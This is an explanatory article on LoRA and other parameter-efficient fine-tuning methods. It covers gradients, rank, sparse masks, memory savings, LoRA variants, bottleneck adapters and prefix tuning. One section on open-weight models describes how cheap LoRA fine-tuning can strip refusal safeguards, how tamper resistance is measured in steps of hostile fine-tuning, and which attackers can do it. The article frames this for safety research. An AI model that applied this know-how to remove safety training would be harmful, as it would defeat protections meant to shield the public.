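# LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning on frozen, sparse and deliberately hidden base weights

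## Fine-tuning, frozen weights and sparse weights

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In full-parameter fine-tuning, every number the model learned may change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes or adds only a small set of numbers and keeps the rest fixed. The best-known PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for language models so large that retraining every parameter for each new task had become impractical. PEFT lets a hospital adapt a model to its medical notes at modest cost. It also lets someone train away a model's refusals at modest cost, so it matters to AI safety as well as engineering.

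### One step of training

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the layer below by a table called a weight matrix, whose entries are the weights. A matrix with three rows and three columns turns three numbers into three new ones, and each of its nine weights sets how strongly one input contributes to one output. The parameters are the weights plus a few other learned numbers, such as constants that a layer adds after multiplying.

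Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. A training step multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

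Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, so the output is 6, but the right answer is 10. The squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The output rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 5, where the loss is zero.

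With a learning rate of 0.3, the same first step moves the weight to 7.8, far beyond 5, and raises the loss to 31.36, almost double what it was. The largest learning rate that works depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. In this example the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is 8. On a bowl-shaped loss like this one, the steps grow instead of shrinking once the learning rate passes 2 divided by the curvature, which here is 0.25. If the input were 20 instead of 2, the curvature would be 800 and the limit 0.0025.

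A large model's loss can be nearly flat when its billions of weights move together in one direction and very steep when they move in another. A learning rate that works well in the flat directions may ruin the model in the steep ones. Adam, the optimiser that Hu and colleagues use, reduces this problem by scaling the step for each weight separately, but does not eliminate it.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and freezing

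Pre-training starts from random weights and repeats such steps over a very large body of general data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning takes far fewer steps of the same kind, on different data.

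Developers usually fine-tune a model before anyone else sees it, for instance to make it follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues use "base model" only for the model that pre-training produces. Here, "base weights" is broader and means the weights from which a given round of fine-tuning starts, which may already reflect the developer's safety training.

Full-parameter fine-tuning produces a new model as large as the old one. Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. Each stored copy took up 350 gigabytes, and ten tasks would require ten copies. During training, the optimiser also keeps running records for every weight it may change, so training needs much more memory than the model's size suggests. PEFT avoids most of this storage and memory use by freezing the base weights.

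A frozen weight is not updated during training, but it still takes part in the computation, and gradients still pass through it to other weights. For example, an input of 1 multiplied by a weight a = 2 and then by a weight b = 3 gives 6, while the right answer is 9. If b is frozen and a is trained on the squared error, the gradient for a is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 × 1 = −18, where the 3 is the frozen weight. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves a to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, while b stays at 3. If b were frozen at 0 instead, the gradient for a would also be 0, and training could not change a. The values of the frozen weights therefore affect what the trainable weights can learn.

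Nothing in a file of weights enforces freezing. Whoever runs the next round of training decides afresh what to freeze.

### Rank

PEFT methods differ in which numbers they train. LoRA's choice depends on the rank of a matrix, meaning the number of independent directions that the matrix uses. The simplest case is a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

```
| 1 |                    |  4   5   6 |
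| 2 |  x  [ 4  5  6 ]  = |  8  10  12 |
| 3 |                    | 12  15  18 |
```

Each entry on the right is one number from the column times one number from the row, so six numbers determine all nine entries. Every row of the result is a multiple of (4, 5, 6). Multiplying the matrix by any three numbers gives a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so all its outputs lie along one direction and its rank is 1. Adding a second column-times-row product would raise the rank to 2 if its column is not a multiple of the first column and its row is not a multiple of the first row. The highest rank a 3-by-3 matrix can have is 3, which is called full rank.

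According to Hu and colleagues, the weight matrices of a neural network typically have full rank. LoRA freezes such a matrix and restricts only the rank of the correction added to it, which is the product of two thin trainable matrices. The saving in trainable parameters grows with the size of the matrix. A square matrix of side 12,288, the width that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it takes 24,576 numbers and can still change every entry.

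Low rank is therefore not the same as having many zeros. The 3-by-3 matrix above has rank 1 but no zeros. A 3-by-3 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, even though six of its nine entries are zero.

### Masks, and what they leave alone

"Sparse" means having many zeros, and researchers use the word for several largely unrelated things. They usually describe them with a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix. The meanings differ in when the mask is applied and what it is applied to. The table below uses one row of four weights and the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 throughout.

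| | Row before | Row after | Weights where the mask has a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse base weights | 0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0 | become exactly zero |
| Sparse update | 0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | keep their trained values |
| Hidden subset | 0.3, −0.1, −0.6, 0.2 (random) | 0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | keep their random starting values |

Sparse base weights come from pruning, in which an engineer deletes some of a model's weights to save memory or computation. A sparse update is a change made during fine-tuning. The weight matrix is dense before and after the update, and only the difference between the two versions has many zeros.

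*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pre-trains only a hidden subset of the weights, marked by a secret mask. The other weights, the frozen complement, stay at their random initial values but are still used in every computation. The two other cases in the table start from the published row, and you can't tell from its numbers alone which weights were trained. The paper calls the marked weights a sparse subnetwork, which can be misleading, because the mask covers 70% of the model by default and no weights are set to zero.

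A LoRA correction fits none of these descriptions because it is low-rank and usually dense. Adding it to a matrix therefore changes weights both inside and outside any mask.

### Open weights and safeguards

This matters beyond the developer because many models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from fully open release, because most open-weight models come without their training data or training code. Releasing the weights has considerable benefits, since outsiders can study the model, adapt it to languages its developer neglected, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

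Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because a hosting site can take down its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

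Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard broadly, as any measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. For a model served over the internet, that includes filtering inputs and outputs, checking who the customers are, and closing accounts. None of these protections carry over to a downloaded model, because the person running it can delete the filters. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. From here on, "safeguard" means only training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or lack hazardous knowledge. A model trained to refuse a question may still hold the answer in its weights.

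Such a safeguard consists of particular weight values, which fine-tuning changes. A developer who sells fine-tuning as an online service can at least inspect the data, turn down a job or test the result, although Tse and colleagues note that customers have still managed to override safeguards. Someone who has the weights chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to freeze, on hardware that the developer never sees. A licence can forbid harmful fine-tuning, but it does not make it technically harder.

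Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them harder. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights of a released model, and researchers often measure it in steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but the best result they know of under attack by a separate team is a few hundred steps. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did much better by removing text on dual-use biology from the data before pre-training. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. However, Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

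LoRA affects how hard it is to modify an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues group the people who might do so by their skill and resources. Ordinary users do not change weights. Skilled developers with a single machine use publicly available LoRA and model-editing tools, and only professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning. One person with modest equipment can remove a safeguard and upload the result for everybody else. A defence that stops full fine-tuning but not LoRA would therefore stop the better-equipped attackers but not the more numerous ones working on a single machine.

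A defence tested on full-parameter fine-tuning may still fail against LoRA, even though full-parameter fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can. Resistance to every possible full-parameter run would imply resistance to LoRA, but researchers test only some runs, with certain data and learning rates. Each run takes its own path from the released weights, and LoRA takes different paths from the same starting point. Casper and colleagues find that existing defences that simulate an attack during training each cover only a narrow class of attacks, and that measures which look robust against some forms of tampering can fail against others. One of the two questions the following sections try to answer is why a defence tested on full-parameter training may not cover LoRA.

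The other question is whether hiding which weights were trained would help. Wang and colleagues argue that it would. They assume that the loss is fairly flat in the directions that pre-training explored and steeper in those it never touched, so someone fine-tuning without the mask of trained weights keeps moving in steep directions and damaging the model. A LoRA user without the mask cannot avoid changing the weights that pre-training left frozen, because the LoRA correction spreads over the whole matrix. But the correction moves in very few directions, which training selects because they lower the loss, and it is far from obvious that these would be the steep ones.

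## How a low-rank adapter is trained, step by step

A LoRA run starts from a trained weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, which turns n input numbers into m outputs. The training software freezes W and creates two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and n columns, and B, with m rows and r columns. The user picks the rank r, usually somewhere between 1 and a few hundred. For an input x, the layer's output h is then

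```
h = Wx + (α/r) B A x
```

The user also picks α, a fixed number that scales the correction. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the model's first outputs are exactly those of the base model.

Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, one for each row of A, and multiplying those by B gives the correction's m outputs. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) writes the result as a weighted sum of B's columns, with weights set by A and the input. So the rows of A determine which features of the input can affect the correction, and the columns of B determine the directions in which it can move the output. With a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, computing Ax and then B(Ax) takes 131,072 multiplications for each input, whereas forming BA first would take 268 million.

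The user decides which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the matrices of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. In most experiments they adapted only the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each layer.

### The gradients of A and B

The adapted matrix is W′ = W + (α/r)BA, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′. Full-parameter fine-tuning would use G directly, but LoRA needs the gradients for B and A. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives them by tracing how a small change in either factor changes W′, and how that in turn changes the loss.

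Suppose the entry of B in row i and column k rises by a tiny amount. Row i of W′ then changes by that amount times α/r times row k of A, and no other row changes. The effect on the loss is the sum of those changes, each multiplied by the matching entry in row i of G. Likewise, a tiny rise in the entry of A in row k and column j changes only column j of W′, in proportion to column k of B. Collecting the results for all entries gives

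```
gradient for B  =  (α/r) G Aᵀ
gradient for A  =  (α/r) Bᵀ G
```

where the raised T means that rows and columns have swapped places.

Each factor's gradient contains the other factor, which is why B starts at zero and A starts at random values. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither factor would ever change. If both were random, BA would not be zero and would degrade the model before training began, unless the user subtracted the initial BA from W. With only B at zero, B still gets a nonzero gradient on the first step, although A does not. Starting A at zero and B at random values would also work. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, starting B at zero gave better results and worked across a wider range of learning rates.

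The first step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, therefore leaves A alone and sets B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ. Multiplying by A and by α/r again gives the change in the whole matrix:

```
LoRA, first step:             −η (α/r)² G AᵀA
full-parameter, first step:   −η G
```

The two differ by the scale (α/r)² and by the factor AᵀA, an n-by-n matrix of rank at most r. Multiplying G by AᵀA removes the part of each row of G that is perpendicular to all the rows of A. Averaged over many random draws of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average first step points the same way as the full gradient. But each run uses only one draw. At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, the rows of A span only 16 of 4,096 dimensions, which on average contain about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length. A small enough step still lowers the loss, because it follows the remaining part of the gradient downhill.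 As *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) points out, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning thus take different first steps even on identical training examples.

### A 3-by-3 example at rank 1

Take this frozen matrix and input:

```
      | 1  0  2 |         | 1 |          | 3 |
W  =  | 0  1  1 |    x =  | 2 |    Wx =  | 3 |
      | 1  1  0 |         | 1 |          | 3 |
```

Let the right answer be (5, 3, 2). The errors are −2, 0 and 1, so the squared-error loss is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The gradient for the whole matrix is twice the column of errors times the input written as a row:

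```
      | −4  −8  −4 |
G  =  |  0   0   0 |
      |  2   4   2 |
```

Let the random draw for A be the row (1, 0, 1), with r = 1, α = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. Then GAᵀ is the column (−8, 0, 4), and the gradient for B is twice that, (−16, 0, 8). B moves from zero to (0.16, 0, −0.08). The change in the matrix is 2BA, shown here beside the change from a full-parameter step at the same learning rate:

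```
        LoRA                     full-parameter
|  0.32  0   0.32 |         |  0.04   0.08   0.04 |
|  0     0   0    |         |  0      0      0    |
| −0.16  0  −0.16 |         | −0.02  −0.04  −0.02 |
```

The full-parameter step changes the middle column most because the second input is the largest. LoRA can't change that column yet because the middle entry of A is zero. The LoRA step moves the output to (3.64, 3, 2.68) and lowers the loss to 2.31, compared with 3.87 for the full-parameter step. LoRA lowers the loss more because the change in its output is proportional to the square of the scale. With α = 1, the loss would have fallen only to 4.23.

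On the second step B is no longer zero, so A changes too. The new errors are −1.36, 0 and 0.68, which give A a gradient of about (−1.09, −2.18, −1.09). A becomes (1.011, 0.022, 1.011) and B becomes (0.269, 0, −0.134). The loss drops to 0.99, and the middle column of the correction is no longer zero, although its top entry is only 0.012. If the user had frozen A, that column would have stayed at zero no matter how long training ran.

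### Later steps

Once both factors are nonzero, one simultaneous step changes the adapted matrix by

```
−η (α/r)² ( G AᵀA + B BᵀG )  +  η² (α/r)³ G AᵀBᵀG
```

*LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives this expansion with the scale set to 1. The term GAᵀA restricts the gradient to input directions in A, and BBᵀG restricts it to output directions in B. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) describes a LoRA step as following the full gradient projected approximately onto the spaces that the two factors span. The last term appears because A and B change at the same time. It is small when the learning rate is small, but Tastan and colleagues find that it can slow convergence noticeably.

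*LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) shows that if A stays frozen, every step works exactly like the first, so the total update is the sum of the full gradients, each multiplied by the original AᵀA. If both factors train, this sum is only the leading term for small steps, and its error over a long run depends on how far the weights move. Dayi and Chen (2025), in *Low-rank fine-tuning lies between lazy training and feature learning*, analysed a two-layer network whose target differed from the base by a rank-1 change about as large as the weights themselves. They found that training behaved differently from the simplified picture in which the network stays close to its starting point. Their network is far simpler than a language model, but the result is reason enough not to infer the end of a LoRA run from its first step.

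Many pairs of factors give the same correction, which also complicates training. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. *PRISM*, by Wang and Zhang, addresses this in private fine-tuning, where the trainer adds random noise to hide individual training examples. The same noise in the factors can distort the product by very different amounts, depending on how the scale is split between B and A. Ordinary training has a milder form of the problem. In the step above, doubling B and halving A multiplies the BBᵀG term by four and divides the GAᵀA term by four, so two adapters with identical outputs can differ after the next step.

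Most LoRA users train with Adam. Its first step moves each entry of B by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the resulting change to the weight matrix is proportional to α/r, rather than to (α/r)² as in plain gradient descent. Hu and colleagues note that tuning α under Adam is much like tuning the learning rate, and they set α to the first rank they tried.

### Where the memory saving comes from

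For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each. Together they have 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. For an m-by-n matrix at rank r, this share is r(m + n)/(mn). Doubling the rank doubles the share, and doubling the side of a square matrix halves it.

The frozen matrix still has to be in memory, so LoRA saves memory by reducing what training stores besides it. Adam keeps two running averages for each trainable number, one of its gradients and one of their squares. He and colleagues note that these averages need 32-bit precision even in mixed-precision training. For the matrix above, with 16-bit weights and gradients, the memory adds up as follows.

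| | Full-parameter | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 33.6 MB | 33.6 MB |
| A and B | none | 0.3 MB |
| Gradients | 33.6 MB | 0.3 MB |
| Adam's records | 134.2 MB | 1.0 MB |
| Total | 201.3 MB | 35.1 MB |

Neither total includes activations, the intermediate results that training keeps from the forward pass in order to compute gradients. LoRA saves much less there.

The LoRA column has no entry for G because the software never has to compute it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* writes G as the product of the layer's output gradient and its inputs. The gradient for B needs only the output gradient and the r numbers in Ax, which the forward pass has already produced. The gradient for A needs only the inputs and the product of Bᵀ and the output gradient.

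In 2021, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the GPU memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the model itself. With adapters of rank 4 on the query and value matrices, they had to save only 35 megabytes for each task. Storing a hundred adapted models would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Accuracy on their three GPT-3 tasks was about the same as with full-parameter fine-tuning. The frozen weights still take up most of the memory, which is why engineers went on to quantise them.

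Researchers disagree about whether LoRA also reduces computation. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on each GPU with LoRA, up from 32.5 without it, and attributed the gain to skipping the gradient for most parameters. He and colleagues call the reduction a popular misconception and say LoRA's extra multiplications are especially noticeable on a single GPU. With many GPUs, LoRA can still shorten training because the GPUs exchange less data. Any saving probably depends more on the hardware and software than on LoRA itself.

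### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

After training, the user can compute W + (α/r)BA once and save the result as an ordinary matrix. Merging the adapter from the 3-by-3 example after its first step gives:

```
| 1.32  0   2.32 |
| 0     1   1    |
| 0.84  1  −0.16 |
```

The merged matrix has the same shape as W and takes no longer to use. This was a selling point in 2021, because bottleneck adapters slow the model down by adding layers that it must run in sequence. Anyone with the adapter can subtract the correction from the merged matrix to recover W, apart from rounding error, and then add a different one. Merging is harder when the base weights are pruned or quantised, because the sum generally won't keep the zeros of pruned weights or fit the coarse grid of values used for quantised ones.

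Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can therefore publish either a small adapter, which others combine with the original model, or a merged model, which looks like any other set of dense weights. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the merged weights and see that the difference has low rank, but without the original there is no simple way to tell that LoRA was used.

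A company that serves many customers has good reason not to merge, because each merged model is a full copy and requests for different copies cannot share the large multiplication by W. Hu and colleagues suggested keeping one copy and swapping adapters by adding and subtracting them, but then only one adapter is active at a time. The system in *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate. It gathers requests for different adapters into one batch, computes Wx for all of them together, and then adds each customer's small correction. The corrections require extra computation, but much less than the shared multiplication saves.

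Adapters also take little storage. In a model with 32 layers and four 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices per layer, a rank-16 adapter covering all of these matrices has 16.8 million parameters, which take up about 34 megabytes at 16 bits each. A thousand such adapters fit in 34 gigabytes of main memory. S-LoRA keeps them all there and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, fetching the next batch's adapters while the current batch runs.

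Adapters of different ranks leave gaps in GPU memory as they are loaded and removed. So do the stored intermediate results for each user's text, which grow with its length. Sheng and colleagues put both into one pool of equal-sized pages, each holding one vector of the model's width, so a factor of rank 16 fills 16 pages. They reported serving thousands of adapters on a single GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program that then had only basic LoRA support. Those comparisons are from 2023 and are weak evidence of the relative speed of current software.

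### Variants of LoRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to this recipe. The table lists some of the better-known ones, with the number of trainable values each one has for the same 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16.

| Method | Adapted matrix | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | W + (α/r)BA | 131,072 |
| rsLoRA | W + (α/√r)BA | 131,072 |
| DoRA | W + (α/r)BA, with each row rescaled to a trainable length | 135,168 |
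| PiSSA | (W − B₀A₀) + BA, where B₀ and A₀ are the starting factors | 131,072 |
| VeRA | W plus a frozen random BA, rescaled by two trainable vectors | 4,112 |
| LoRA-XS | W + BRA, with B and A frozen and a small matrix R trained between them | 256 |
| LoFT | W + BA, with a modified optimiser | 131,072 |

rsLoRA changes only the scale. The first-step formula contains (α/r)²AᵀA, and the average size of AᵀA grows in proportion to r, because each row of A adds its own contribution. The size of the step is therefore proportional to α²/r. With α fixed, going from rank 16 to rank 256 makes the average first step 16 times smaller, so a user who raises the rank to give the adapter more capacity also slows its learning without meaning to. Replacing α/r with α/√r removes the dependence on rank. The calculation is for plain gradient descent, and a user who tunes the learning rate separately at each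 rank can correct for the scale anyway.

DoRA separates the direction of each row of weights from its length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA lets the low-rank correction change the row's direction, divides the result by its new length, and multiplies it by a trainable number that starts at the original length. He and colleagues say the motive is that larger changes of direction tend to come with larger changes of length in LoRA, while full-parameter fine-tuning shows a slight tendency the other way. The total change to W is usually no longer low-rank, because multiplying the rows of W by different numbers can produce a full-rank change. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, DoRA used 75% more GPU memory than plain LoRA, though recomputing activations instead of storing them reduces the difference.

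PiSSA initializes B and A using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of column-times-row products ordered from largest to smallest. The r largest products of W become the starting values of B and A, and the rest of W stays frozen. The model's initial outputs are unchanged, but both factors get a gradient from the first step and training acts directly on W's largest components. Because the frozen part is no longer the published W, someone who receives only the adapter file must repeat the decomposition to use it. The total change to W is BA − B₀A₀, where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values, and it can have rank up to 2r. MiLoRA instead trains the smallest components, to disturb less of the model's existing knowledge. LoRA-GA takes its starting directions from the gradient of W on the new task, so that the first LoRA step is as close as possible to a full-parameter step.

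VeRA and LoRA-XS freeze both outer factors. In VeRA these are random and shared between layers, and training adjusts one vector with r entries and another with m. The user can choose a much higher rank because raising it from 16 to 256 increases the number of trainable values only from 4,112 to 4,352. LoRA-XS takes the frozen factors from the singular value decomposition of W and trains only the r-by-r matrix between them. LoRA-SB, which He and colleagues describe, has the same form but takes its factors from the gradient. In LoRA-XS and LoRA-SB, the frozen factors determine which input and output directions the correction can use, so training cannot undo a poor choice. VeRA fixes only the input directions, because its m-entry vector rescales each output separately, which can change the output directions.

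LoFT changes the optimiser. Adam's records are averages over past steps, but past gradients for B depended on earlier values of A, so the records for B become outdated when A changes. Tastan and colleagues convert the old records to the current factors at each step. They also update A and B alternately, which removes the η² term, and rescale each gradient so that doubling one factor and halving the other makes no difference. At full rank, the method is identical to AdamW, the standard version of Adam for language models.

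LoFT uses more memory than LoRA. Converting the squared-gradient record exactly requires storing (m + n)r² numbers, or 2.1 million for the example matrix, which is 16 times as many as the adapter has. In the experiments, total memory rose by up to 25.65% over LoRA. Without that conversion, the increase stayed below 6% and performance fell by about 0.1%.

### Do the variants beat well-tuned LoRA?

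Papers on LoRA variants often report large gains. Tastan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions at rank 16, and average accuracy was 68.7% with LoRA, 79.7% with DoRA and 80.5% with LoFT. On Llama-3-8B, the three methods were within 0.7 points of each other. If a method improves accuracy by 12 points on one model and by less than one point on another, it may be correcting a bad setting in the baseline.

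In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined how 64 papers had tuned their experiments. Forty-six papers used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. The team then compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, PiSSA and LoFT, over learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the ten methods' best mathematics scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other.

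Comparing two methods at only one learning rate can make one look better even when they perform about equally at their best rates. In runs on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA scored 20.7% on mathematics and LoRA scored 17.5%. At a rate of about 0.00063, LoRA scored 20.5% and PiSSA scored 19.1%. At their best rates, the two methods differ by 0.2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

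Curvature explains much of the difference in learning rates. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in the trainable parameters at the start of training, and its maximum was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA. PiSSA's best learning rate on Qwen3 was about ten times lower than LoRA's. This makes sense because both of PiSSA's factors start out large, so a small change in either one has a large effect on their product. The match is looser for LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but a best learning rate only about 18 times lower.

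He and colleagues reached a similar result in more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and LoRA 52.8%. At the best rate, LoRA+, which gives B a learning rate 16 times that of A, had the top score of 75.59%, and plain LoRA scored 75.51%. The runs used a single random seed, so the 0.08-point difference is too small to show that LoRA+ is better. On a programming test, only two variants beat LoRA, both marginally.

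These comparisons are strong evidence against the large gains, and weaker evidence against small gains in particular conditions. Lee and colleagues found DoRA about one point ahead of LoRA at rank 8, and PiSSA behind at low ranks but slightly ahead at high ones. They also mention LoRA-One, another variant that starts from the gradient, whose developers did sweep learning rates and still reported about two points over LoRA. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and at 7 and 13 billion they reran only four of the nine variants, so nobody has checked LoFT's 12-point gain on Llama-2-7B in this way. A variant can also be useful without being more accurate. VeRA produces tiny files, and a method that is less sensitive to the learning rate saves work for someone who can do only one run.

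## Bottleneck adapters, prefixes, scaling vectors and sparse updates

LoRA is one of several ways to adapt a model by training a small number of parameters. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that the trained parameters can be new ones or a subset of the model's own. This choice affects what training can change and whether changing the base weights could have produced the same result.

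The parameter counts below are for one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At a width of 4,096, attention has four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The standard feed-forward part has one matrix that expands each token's 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and another that reduces them back to 4,096. Together, these six matrices have 201 million weights. Rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices trains 262,144 parameters, or 0.13% as many.

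### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small trainable layers into BERT, a Google text model. Each of these bottleneck adapters takes a hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at that point. It shrinks h to r numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result to full width and adds it to h:

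```
h + W_up f(W_down h)
```

A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Including the constants added after each multiplication, one adapter has 2dr + d + r parameters at width d, or 135,184 when d = 4,096 and r = 16. Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after attention and another after the feed-forward part, which adds 270,368 parameters per layer. They start both matrices near zero so that h initially passes through almost unchanged. Training sometimes failed when the initial adapter changed h too much.

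On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the adapters averaged 80.0 and full-parameter fine-tuning 80.4. Adapter tuning trained 3.6% as many parameters for each task, so nine adapted models took up 1.3 times the space of one BERT model instead of nine times. The best adapter width ranged from 8 on the smallest dataset to 256 on a much larger one. A later survey, *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), reports that a single adapter after the feed-forward part does about as well as two.

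Because of the nonlinear function f, an adapter is not equivalent to a change in the previous layer's weights. Suppose h is a single number and the adapter adds ReLU(h). An input of 1 becomes 2, but an input of −1 stays at −1, and multiplying h by a constant can't do both. Without f, the adapter could be merged into the layer before it. If h = Wx, the output would be (W + W_up W_down W)x, which is a low-rank change to W.

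### Prompts and prefixes

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers before the first layer. Prompt tuning places a few extra lists in front of the user's text and trains them directly, so they need not correspond to real words. Sixteen lists of 4,096 numbers take 65,536 parameters for the whole model. Prefix tuning adds trainable positions in every layer, and 16 positions at the same width take 131,072 parameters per layer.

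*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that training vectors only at the input did much worse than training a prefix in every layer. Longer prefixes helped up to about 200 positions for summarisation, but only up to 10 for turning tables into text. Users often generate the prefix from a smaller set of numbers through a temporary network instead of training it directly. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024), Le, Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is a key reason why prefix tuning can match full-parameter fine-tuning. Generating the prefix this way ties together its two kinds of vector, so estimating them takes fewer training examples.

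Those two kinds are keys and values. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's hidden state by three of the layer's matrices. It then scores every visible token by comparing that token's key with the current query. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The layer outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

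Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1, and their values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 20. Their attention shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is 8. Adding a prefix position with an exponentiated score of 10 and a value of 4 doubles the total score to 20. The three tokens' shares halve to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first token still gets twice the attention of the second. The prefix gets the remaining 0.5, and the output becomes 6.

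Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that this holds in general. If t is the attention layer's original output, λ the share of attention that goes to a one-position prefix, and v the prefix's value, the new output is

```
(1 − λ) t + λ v
```

The prefix adds one term to the denominator of every content token's attention share and leaves the numerators unchanged, so it cannot change the relative attention among those tokens. It can only move the output towards v. How far the output moves depends on the content, because λ depends on the query, but v is the same for every input. A longer prefix has several values to mix, so the direction can vary, but only within the space those values span. When Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the mix varied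 little in practice.

Full-parameter fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and with them the attention scores. In the example, it might reverse the scores to 1, 3 and 6, which gives an output of 13. A prefix with a value of 18 also gives 13, but it doesn't change the relative attention among the original tokens. If the next input has the same query and keys but the values 20, 0 and 10, the reversed scores give 8 and the prefix gives 15.5.

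### When a prefix is enough

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full-parameter fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0%. They also trained another small model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. The input did not indicate which task to do, so accuracy on each was around 25%. A one-position prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%, because the model could already do all four tasks and the prefix only had to select one.

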